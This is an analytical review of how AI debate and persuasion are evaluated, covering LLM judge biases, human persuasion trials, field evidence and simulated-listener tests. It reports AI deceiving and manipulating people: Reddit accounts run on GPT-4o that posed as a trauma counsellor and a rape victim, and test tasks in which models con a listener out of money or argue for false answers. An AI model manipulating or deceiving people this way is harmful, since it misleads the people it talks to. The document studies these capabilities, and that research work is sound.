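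The organisers of the competition that produced these debates had asked human annotators whether each reply was informative enough, factually sound, relevant and clear. On F1, a standard accuracy score that rewards passing good replies and penalises passing bad ones, the six models scored between 0.51 and 0.64, while a baseline that seems to have passed every reply scored 0.67. The models did worst on factual soundness. The annotators approved about 24% of all replies on this criterion, but only 15% to 18% of those that the models had passed, so a model's approval was a slightly bad sign. Part of the reason is that the annotators' standard included support from retrieved evidence, which the models' prompt apparently left out.

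In one exchange that could be judged without evidence, a simulated user argued that the Earth is round. GPT-4.1 was supposed to argue back but gave more reasons why the Earth is round. The annotators failed this reply on all four criteria, but all six models passed it on all four.

The LLM Debate Benchmark reports that its judges give the same verdict about 58% of the time, or about 85% if near-ties are left out. The margins by which they prefer one side have a correlation of about 0.43.

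Whether 58% agreement is good depends on how much agreement chance would produce, and that depends on how often the judges call a tie. If they always named a winner and each side won half the debates, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.16. If ties and wins for each side were equally common, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be 0.37, which is still low. Without near-ties, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.70, but that covers only debates with a clear winner, where agreement is easiest.

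A correlation of 0.43 means that one judge's margins account for only about 18% of the variation in another's (0.43 squared). Averaging several judges helps. If *r* is the correlation between single judges, the expected correlation between the averages of two panels of *k* judges is

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.43, this gives 0.69 for panels of three and 0.79 for panels of five. But a high figure only means that another panel of similar judges would give similar results. If all the judges overrate polished prose, averaging their scores won't remove the error.

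These figures support claims about large gaps in the ranking but not about small ones. Two models 20 points apart on the 400-point scale should split their debates about 53 to 47, and many of those debates will be close, when judges disagree most. Telling 53% from an even split would take nearly 1,200 debates between the two models, and the June 2026 snapshot has only 3,138 debates for all its models together. Results against shared opponents add some information, but probably not enough. So we can reasonably say that these judges prefer a model to one 160 points below it, but not that the fifth model debates better than the sixth. An organiser can test this by recalculating the ranking without each judge in turn, and can then report models that swap places as tied.

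### Position, length and family

Human and LLM judges can both have position bias, a preference for whichever side comes first or last. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The LLM judge that Carro and colleagues used in sequential debates favoured the second speaker, so an organiser can't guess the direction of the bias in advance.

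The usual test for position bias is to show the judge the same two texts in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie if the verdict changes. Swapping the order works for simultaneous debates, where the two speeches in each round can trade places. In a sequential debate it would put rebuttals before the arguments they answer, so the organiser has to run the debate again with the other side opening. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compared five models as judges of chatbot answers, found very little position bias, and swapping the order made three of the models less accurate on deliberately tricky pairs. It is therefore worth measuring the bias before trying to correct it.

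Length bias also varies by model. In the same comparison, three models clearly preferred expanded answers, GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. Style mattered more than position for all five. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both LLM judges and people. To test for these biases, a debate organiser can pad one side's speeches without adding points, or add headings and invented citations, then ask for a new verdict.

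A judge may also favour models from its own family, perhaps because their style resembles its own. High scores alone don't prove this, since those models may simply be better, so the judge's scores have to be compared with people's. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge gave work produced with GPT models an average of 3.85, while human raters gave it 3.52. For work produced with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The judge therefore scored the GPT work 0.33 higher than people did and the Claude work 0.16 higher, and family bias might explain the difference of 0.17. Judges from the Claude and Llama families also preferred the GPT-4.1 speeches to the experts' speeches, so family bias can't be the whole explanation for that preference.

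### Deciding the winner by rules

Formal rules seem to avoid these problems because no one has to judge which side was more convincing. Robinson and colleagues built a debating platform, PERSUASIO, on rules that Henry Prakken published in 2006. The platform labels each sentence as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving reasons, asking a neutral question, conceding or retracting. The first speaker opens with a one-sentence claim, and the second speaker opposes it. A side loses by conceding the other's opening claim or withdrawing its own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw.

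The nine AI systems were three versions of each model: the plain model, a team of cooperating agents, and a team with a database of political arguments. These systems and the 13 computer science students, 22 debaters in all, held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare: 144 between AI systems, 36 between a student and an AI system, and 12 between students. For the crowd ranking, 3,234 people read pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. Seven people judged each pair, for a total of 9,702 judgements.

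Individual raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa for any number of raters, was 0.188. But each pair of debaters received 42 judgements, so much of the individual variation averaged out. Left-leaning raters ordered only 3% of debater pairs differently from the whole crowd, and right-leaning raters 11%. This is a good reason to use many crowd raters, though each group's rankings match the crowd's partly because the group is included in the crowd.

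The crowd and formal rankings put 38% of pairs in opposite orders, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings. Under the formal rules, the AI systems no longer took all the top places, but their mean rank was still better than the students' (8 against 14). Robinson and colleagues write that six students reached the top ten, but their ranking shows five.

Robinson and colleagues call the formal result logical persuasiveness and take it as evidence about sound reasoning. The rules are too weak to support that reading, because they don't check whether a reason is true or whether it supports the claim. The result therefore mainly shows who gave up. A debater can get at least a draw by ignoring every good objection, but loses at once by saying "you've convinced me", even if changing their mind was reasonable. The result also depends on the opening sentence. "The state should play some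 part in healthcare" is much easier to defend than "the state should run all healthcare", so a debater who starts with the first has less reason to retreat.

Applying the rules still takes judgement. A language model decides whether a sentence concedes the opening claim or only a smaller point, and each AI system judged whether it had lost. Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-4o's labelling of moves on 60 sentences, where it scored about 0.6 out of 1, mainly because it confused the two kinds of question. The test did not cover the separate step of deciding whether a speaker has given up the opening claim. The teams of agents also included a component for drafting concessions, which might have made them more likely to concede and so affected the ranking. Each student took part in only about five debates, too few for a reliable rank.

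So the formal ranking is not a fair standard for ordinary argument, where people can concede a point or narrow a claim and still have the better case. The rules would suit something like cross-examination, where the aim is to get the other side to withdraw a statement. For that use, the platform needs an independent adjudicator, which Robinson and colleagues suggest as a next step.

### Whether judges learn from a debate

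When a debate is about a fact, an evaluator can also check whether the debate brings the judge closer to the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, used 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three turns. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers had about half the human judges start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. They gave some model judges a true or false belief in the prompt and tested others without one.

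| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a belief | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a belief | 52.3% | 50.8% |

People's accuracy improved significantly after a debate but not after talking to a single AI advocate, when it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among the models in the table, GPT-5.2 and the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that was given a belief improved significantly, and Gemma 3 4B got significantly worse.

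The title is therefore too sweeping. It describes the change in accuracy, and several models had little room to improve because they already knew most of the answers. After the debates, people were still right less often than any of the larger models without a given belief. The results for models with a given belief are harder to interpret. Their prompt told them to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction.

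Other studies also suggest that there is probably no general rule. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), model judges with human-like personas were more accurate than human judges after debates about disputed facts. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that debate beat one-sided advocacy on code, logic and mathematics when the models were more capable, but opening statements alone worked as well as full debates.

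The October 2026 study is more useful on how to run a panel. People answered separately, and the accuracy of their combined answers, weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus, because judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, whether or not it was right. Seven judges were no better than three. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas. An organiser should therefore collect verdicts separately and spend money on different kinds of judge before adding more of the same.

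### DeepDebater

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system for American policy debate. In this school and college format, two teams give eight speeches in total, built largely from quoted evidence. DeepDebater uses teams of agents running on GPT-4.1-mini to search more than 3 million pieces of evidence from past tournaments and write the speeches. Roush and colleagues report that the system won 17 of 20 rounds against human-written cases.

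In these simulated rounds, the human part of the opposition was an opening speech written in advance, so no human could respond to what DeepDebater said. Gemini read the transcripts and chose the winners, often praising the amount and quality of the evidence in its written reasons. This may be fair, since evidence counts for a lot in policy debate, but references can also sway an LLM judge unduly. Even if every verdict was right, a sample of 20 rounds leaves a 95% confidence interval for the win rate of about 64% to 95%.

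Roush and colleagues had two more models judge the same transcripts. Claude gave DeepDebater 80% of the rounds and GPT-4.1 gave it 83%, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.89 against Gemini. These numbers don't fit single verdicts on 20 rounds, because no whole number of wins out of 20 makes 83%. Claude's kappa doesn't fit either. If Gemini counted 17 wins and Claude 16, one disagreement would give a kappa of 0.83 and three would give 0.48, and no value in between is possible. The figures may be averages over repeated runs. Agreement among the three LLM judges does not show that a human judge would agree with them.

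Five experienced debate coaches rated individual arguments, not whole rounds. They compared three of DeepDebater's arguments with three by people, in a test that the researchers ran three times. The system's arguments averaged 4.32 out of 5 for quality, and the human ones averaged 3.65. This is some evidence that DeepDebater writes good arguments, but it doesn't show that the system can beat a human team. None of the experiments measured whether it changed anyone's mind, despite the word "superpersuasive" in the paper's title.

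## Measuring how far a model changes people's minds

While a debate judge assesses how well each side argues, a persuasion trial measures how far the opinion of the person being argued with moves. This avoids most of the problems with judges. But opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the persuader, and each step of a trial is designed to rule out some of those reasons.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, released June 2026, revised November 2026) reports the most demanding trial so far. Most of the design choices described below come from that trial.

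### The trial, step by step

The persuadee begins by rating their agreement with a claim, usually from 0 to 100. Adjusting for this first rating reduces the number of people a trial needs. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, so an evaluator could compare only their final ratings, but these differ mainly because people disagreed to begin with, and that variation makes the effect harder to detect. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, a trial needs about 580 people in each group (16 × 30² / 5²). If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance (0.8²), and about 210 people in each group are enough.

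Next, a computer randomly assigns the persuadee to a persuader. If people could choose, those who picked the AI might be more open to its arguments. Random assignment is harder with human persuaders because they aren't always online. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues opened their trial for four hours a day, when both human debaters and models were available, and assigned each persuadee on arrival. Otherwise the AI and the debaters might have talked to people at different times of day, and those groups of people might have differed in how easily they were persuaded.

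Every conversation needs to follow the same rules. In this trial the two parties took strict turns, up to a maximum of ten, and the persuadee could leave after the second. Nobody told the persuadees whether they were talking to a person or an AI, which matters because their beliefs about this can affect how far they are persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply but some participants believed they were chatting with a person. Those who thought they had an AI partner argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine.

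Afterwards the persuadee gives the same rating again. A rating after every turn would also show when the opinion changed, which helps in testing how a model responds to its audience. Some people leave before the final rating, and if those annoyed by the persuader are the most likely to leave, the rest will look more persuaded than the whole group was. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of persuadees in each experiment, and in two of the four experiments the losses were lower in the AI and control groups. They therefore recalculated the results on pessimistic assumptions, discarding the people whose ratings most helped the group that had lost fewer people, and the AI still came out ahead.

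The last step is to compare the persuaders with each other and with a control group. Here are some invented averages:

| | Before | After | Change | Effect over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 42 | 57 | +15 | 13 |
| Human persuader | 42 | 51 | +9 | 7 |
| Control conversation | 42 | 44 | +2 | |

The control group moved two points although nobody tried to persuade it. People may rate a claim differently the second time because they have thought about it since, have guessed what the researchers hope to find, or feel agreeable after a pleasant chat. Subtracting those two points, which persuasion didn't cause, leaves the AI 6 points ahead of the human but raises the ratio of their effects from 1.7 (15 to 9) to 1.9 (13 to 7).

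In the trial by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the active control was a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. This controls for the effect of chatting with a friendly AI, but not for the effect of learning about the issue, because the control group never discussed it. A balanced briefing might also have changed people's ratings, and that change would count as persuasion by this measure. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of advocacy needs a second control group, in which the AI explains the issue without taking a side.

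### The AI against people of increasing skill

The trial consisted of four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which had stronger successors by late 2026. The first three experiments were about British policy positions, and in them the models were prompted to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

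Crowd workers paid a flat hourly fee have little reason to try hard, so the researchers recruited stronger human persuaders and paid most of them based on their results.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect over control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour and about £8 a conversation | A four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
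| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour and about £8.50 a conversation | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour | The issues, a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The four best persuaders in each group except the first also won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers, who had held 9,475 conversations in total in the tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

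The last two columns of each row add up to the AI's effect relative to the control. This is 4.7 + 8.2 = 12.9 for random laypeople, 8.3 + 4.6 = 12.9 for the debaters, and 12.8 for each of the other two groups. Someone who would have rated a policy 45 after an ordinary chat would rate it about 58, on average, after talking to the AI.

Elite debaters outscored random crowd workers by 3.6 points, a smaller gap than the one between the debaters and the AI. The most persuasive tenth of the crowd workers already scored 2.5 points above a random worker, so years of competitive debating seem to have added only about one more. The canvassers did slightly worse than this top tenth, perhaps because they were used to talking to people in person.

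The study gives two values for the AI's lead over the debaters. The 4.6 points in the table comes from pooling three experiments. The lead is 6.0 points when the debaters are compared only with the AI conversations in their own experiment. The larger figure is probably better, because random assignment guarantees a fair comparison only between groups that took part at the same time.

Averages could hide a few people who matched the AI, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. The researchers adjusted these estimates towards the group average because each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, and luck strongly affects results from so few. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above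 the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if every persuader had equalled the AI. The study therefore found no human who could reliably beat the AI, though it could easily have missed one who was nearly as good.

The lead also depended on how much the persuadee agreed at the start. It was 8.7 points among people whose first rating was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 among those at the 75th, because people who already agree have little room to raise their rating. Two trials of the same model can therefore give quite different results just because one recruited more sceptics, so evaluators should publish the starting ratings along with the effect.

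### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI, starting with the debaters. They invited them back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation.

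Their effect over the control was now 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, and the AI's lead had fallen to 4.1 points. But the direct estimate of the improvement from coaching was only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have helped a little or not at all.

Then the researchers held some of the AI persuaders to human length and speed. In the first experiment, the debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds. The AI had written 294 words and replied in under a second. Adding a delay was easy. Controlling the length was harder, because models follow a word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length each day to make up for past errors. If *E* is the average they want, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of conversations already collected, the next request is

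(*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the target is an average of 51 words per message, and messages in the first 40% of conversations have averaged 60. The evaluator then has to ask the models for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words per message in the remaining conversations. Evaluators can use this method whenever they need to match lengths, but it matches only the average, and individual messages can still vary widely.

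With this handicap, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. It did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI.

### Whether the amount of information explains the lead

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive mainly because it makes more claims, for three reasons. First, the restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasiveness also fell. Second, persuadees' ratings of the restricted AI fell most for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned (by about 12 points out of 100 each), and only about half as much for making them feel understood. Third, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only the accurate claims lowered this to 75%.

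However, the restriction did more than remove information. It changed length and speed together, so their effects can't be separated. It also raised ratings of how human the AI seemed by 7.5 points. If people argue back more when they think their partner is a person, as Tomaino found, this may explain some of the lost persuasiveness. And the restricted AI still had instructions to persuade through information, which is harder to do in 50-word replies. A model instructed to ask questions or tell a story might have lost less persuasiveness.

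The link between claims and persuasion may not be causal, because the number of claims wasn't assigned at random. A persuadee who is interested in the subject may draw more claims out of the persuader and also be readier to change their mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study with more than 42,000 participants, handled this problem better. It assigned the model's prompts at random, then compared the average number of claims each prompt produced with the attitudes of the people who received it. The most persuasive models were again those that gave the most facts. But a prompt can also change a model's tone and choice of argument, so this comparison can't completely isolate the effect of the facts.

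The published figures allow a rough check of whether the number of claims explains the differences in persuasion. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so the debaters made about 3 claims before coaching and 4.6 after. The AI made 37 claims, about 3.6 doublings from the debaters' 3, and led them by 6.0 points, or 1.65 points per doubling. At that rate, coaching should have gained the debaters about 1.0 point, which is exactly what they gained. But the restricted AI made 12 claims and should have beaten the coached debaters by about 2.3 points, and it only matched them. The number of claims therefore predicts most of the pattern, but people seem to persuade more with each claim than the AI does.

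The chat software also contributed to the gap. It disabled copying and pasting, to stop people from using AI-written text, and it prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. These rules were sensible, but they slowed people down. A campaign volunteer with a file of prepared answers could send much longer messages than these debaters did. The trial's strongest finding is that the AI's lead in typed conversation depends on how much it can write and how fast. It is likely, but less certain, that the facts themselves persuade people.

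### Persuading people to give money

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for for years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to donate, by 6 percentage points, and its donors also gave more.

The original summary describes the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the difference between their effects, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Dividing the AI's 21 pence by those figures gives ratios of 14 and just under 2.

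The donations were also small, at most the £1 bonus. Between 2016 and 2023, the canvassers' firm raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than giving £36.50 of one's own money, and the canvassers' skills may matter more when people have a reason to hesitate. The experiment is still better evidence than a rating, because people gave away money they could have kept.

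### Earlier results with older models

In two widely cited results from 2025, AI was much closer to ordinary people in persuasiveness. The first comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of 600 text debates with 900 people. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5, was randomly assigned a side to argue, debated for about ten minutes and rated their agreement again. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant, and half of the opponents of each kind could see the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The data were collected between December 2023 and February 2024, according to an earlier version of the paper (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024).

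The study's baseline was a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant, and there was no control conversation. The results are changes in the odds that the participant ended up closer to the opponent's view.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
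| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Odds that are 81.2% higher correspond to a win rate of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. If we randomly pick one debate with GPT-4 using personal data and one with a human, GPT-4 is the more persuasive of the two about 64% of the time, excluding ties.

The experiment leaves open whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive, though many readers took the result as proof that it does. Only the first row differs clearly from the baseline, and that comparison changes both the opponent and the data. The test of personal data is the comparison between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. The paper originally reported this difference as significant (*p* = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error. The corrected *p*-value is 0.07, and the interval for the difference runs from −2.9% to +127.6%.

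Larger studies suggest that personalisation adds little. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor messages that drew people into an exchange were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that personalising the arguments also made little difference in the 42,000-person study, although a conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message in that study.

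The GPT-4 experiment also counts against the theory that AI persuades people by writing more. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it still did at least as well as the human debaters, who wrote more. But participants tended to end up more attached to the side they had argued, except in debates against GPT-4 with personal data. This is not surprising, since they had just spent ten minutes defending that side. Persuading someone who has been assigned to argue the opposing side is a different task from persuading someone who is only there to talk.

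The second result comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combines seven studies that compared models directly with people, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. The combined difference was a Hedges' *g* (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the models' lead is 0.6 points, or 2.8 at the top of the interval. On the same assumption, the 8.2-point lead over random laypeople in the 2026 trial would be a *g* of 0.27.

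The parity is an average over very different experiments. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half of the results came from single messages. About three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. When Hölbling and colleagues allowed for the model, the format and the topic together, conversation came out well ahead of single messages. But this analysis estimated six quantities from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. It also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

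Progress in the models surely explains some of the move from parity to a lead of 8 points. But the 2026 trial also let the AI write long replies, gave it the best known strategy and used conversations throughout, and one of its six models, ChatGPT-4o, was already available in 2024. A trial that ran old and new models under the same rules would show how much each change contributed.

### Persuasion outside the study

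Several writers looked for AI's influence in the autumn of 2026 and found very little, although it should be visible somewhere if AI persuades better than world champions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, examined the American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, but the Republicans lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Tadepalli adds that OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations using its models, published in 2024, covered five operations, none of which had reached a real audience.

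He concludes that the experiments test persuasion under the easiest conditions, because volunteers have agreed to talk, they read long messages to the end, and they may not care much about the subject. Simon similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than getting them to agree. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. This saving is much smaller than the low price of running a chatbot would suggest.

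In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts the experimental results but still places AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This is partly because he counts attracting attention, building relationships and spreading new ideologies as persuasion, and a 14-minute chat with a stranger tests none of them. He also thinks that experiments may underrate the models because researchers have to behave ethically. When a team from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o argue on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, its accounts did better than 98% of users. In an OpenAI test with similar arguments, raters had put the same model at about the 78th percentile. However, the Reddit accounts had posed as a trauma counsellor and as a victim of rape, so the result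 was partly due to manipulation.

The advertising figures are weak evidence about conversation, because an advertisement can't answer a viewer's objection, even if an AI made it. An election also has no control group, so the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The 1.7% reply rate is much better evidence, and it fits the experiments quite well. If a campaign texts 1,000 people, 17 reply, and each of the 17 moves by the full 12.9 points, the average movement across all 1,000 is 0.22 points, which is too small for any poll to detect. So an AI could be as persuasive as the trial found and still have almost no visible effect on an election.

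Experiments with voters address another part of the criticism, that people in studies don't care about the subject. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted preferences more than television-style advertisements usually do. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, preferences shifted among Kamala Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump model and Donald Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris one. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect didn't depend on hiding its aim. But they too had agreed to take part, and the experiments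 don't show how many voters would start such a conversation on their own.

A model can also be less persuasive when people believe it is politically biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect in conversations where ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. People would presumably suspect bias from the start if a campaign openly ran the chatbot, whereas the AI in most trials has no prior reputation.

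A change in opinion measured a minute after a conversation may not last. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their persuadees again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Lin and colleagues, who followed up sooner, found that about a third of the original effect remained after more than a month. The effects can therefore outlast the conversation, but most of the change disappears within months. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

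All of these trials used text. A reply of 294 words takes about two minutes to say aloud, and few listeners would sit through several of them without interrupting. If the AI is more persuasive because it writes more, its lead should be smaller in speech, even without any advantage that people get from their voice or face. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and that a friend or a family doctor might do better.

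An evaluator who wants to know the effect outside a study has to randomise earlier, at the moment of contact. A computer randomly picks which people receive a message from the chatbot, and the researchers then survey everyone in both groups, including people who never replied to the chatbot. This measures the effect per person contacted, which accounts for the attention problem. With the figures used at the start of this section, such a trial would need more than 100,000 people in each group to detect a movement of 0.22 points.

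It is much cheaper to study situations where people come to the AI themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book from a selection in which one in five was sponsored, so random choice would give a rate of 20%. Between 22% and 61% chose a sponsored book, depending on the form of promotion. The participants were again recruited for an experiment, but someone who asks an assistant what to read is already paying attention to it, whereas a political campaign has to compete for attention.

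## Using language models as stand-in listeners

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and some of the tests that matter most for safety would be unethical, such as measuring how much money an AI could con out of volunteers. Many evaluators therefore use a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. It costs little, is available at any hour and retains nothing between conversations, so every persuader can start from the same point.

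Using language models as listeners makes large persuasion studies possible. Dementaviciute and colleagues designed their comparison of nine persuasion tests to include 2,480 attempts from each of fifteen models, or 37,200 in total. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues needed about eight months to collect half as many conversations with people. But a test with a simulated listener measures how one model affects another, and its result may not carry over to people.

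### Keeping the listener fixed

A persuasion score depends on both parties, so two persuaders are comparable only if they face the same persuadee. In three of the nine tests, as first published, however, each model played its own persuadee. A new model that was better at persuading but also harder to persuade might then score no higher than the old one. Dementaviciute and colleagues instead gave every persuader the same persuadee, GPT-4.1-mini, and used GPT-4o wherever a test needed an LLM judge. Neither was among the fifteen models tested.

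They also used dated versions of both, because companies update models without changing their names. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), which reports the company's safety tests of o1, warns that its persuasion results may differ slightly from those published for an earlier model because GPT-4o had since changed. In the public version of one of these tests, the UK AI Security Institute's *MakeMeSay*, the model under test also plays the persuadee and the judge unless the evaluator chooses other models, so an evaluator can easily fail to keep those two roles constant.

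The persuadee's instructions also affect the result. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay*, where the persuader tries to obtain money, the evaluator can choose one of three sets of instructions. The "balanced" persuadee is careful with money, the "guarded" one knows that the other party will try to deceive it, and the "generous" one wants to give its money away as soon as possible. A donation from the generous persuadee is very weak evidence of the persuader's skill. In another test, where the persuader makes a harmless request, Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the persuadee agreed to almost everything until they told it to resist.

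The instructions given to the simulated listener can also change the ranking. In one of the nine tests, models try to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, using one persona who is easy to persuade and one who is hard. The rank correlation between the fifteen models' results with the two personas was −0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical orderings, 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed. With only fifteen models, −0.30 could easily be chance, so the orderings may be unrelated rather than opposed. Either way, an evaluator who used only one persona would have got a ranking that the other did not support.

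Every model needs the same items and the same number of turns, because some items are easier than others and a persuader with fifteen turns has more chances than one with ten.

### What counts as success

The nine tests score persuasion in very different ways.

| Test | The persuader's task | The score |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Change in the persuadee's rating of the claim |
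| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Change in the persuadee's stated intention |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | An LLM judge's rating of the attempt |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | How often an LLM judge prefers the text to one by GPT-4 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Rating by a small model trained on human judgements |
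| False Claim | Write a paragraph supporting a false answer | How often the persuadee then gives that answer |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a three-way debate | How far the other two move to that answer |
| MakeMePay | Act as a con artist and ask for money | Average donation out of $100 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a secret word | Share of games won |

Dementaviciute and colleagues class the first five as rational persuasion and the last four as manipulation. The distinction is a little rough, since the prompt for Benign Request lists fifteen manipulative strategies the persuader can use, though the goal doesn't require them. That test also records whether the persuadee agreed but doesn't include this in the score. Rationale and Rewrite Text have no persuadee.

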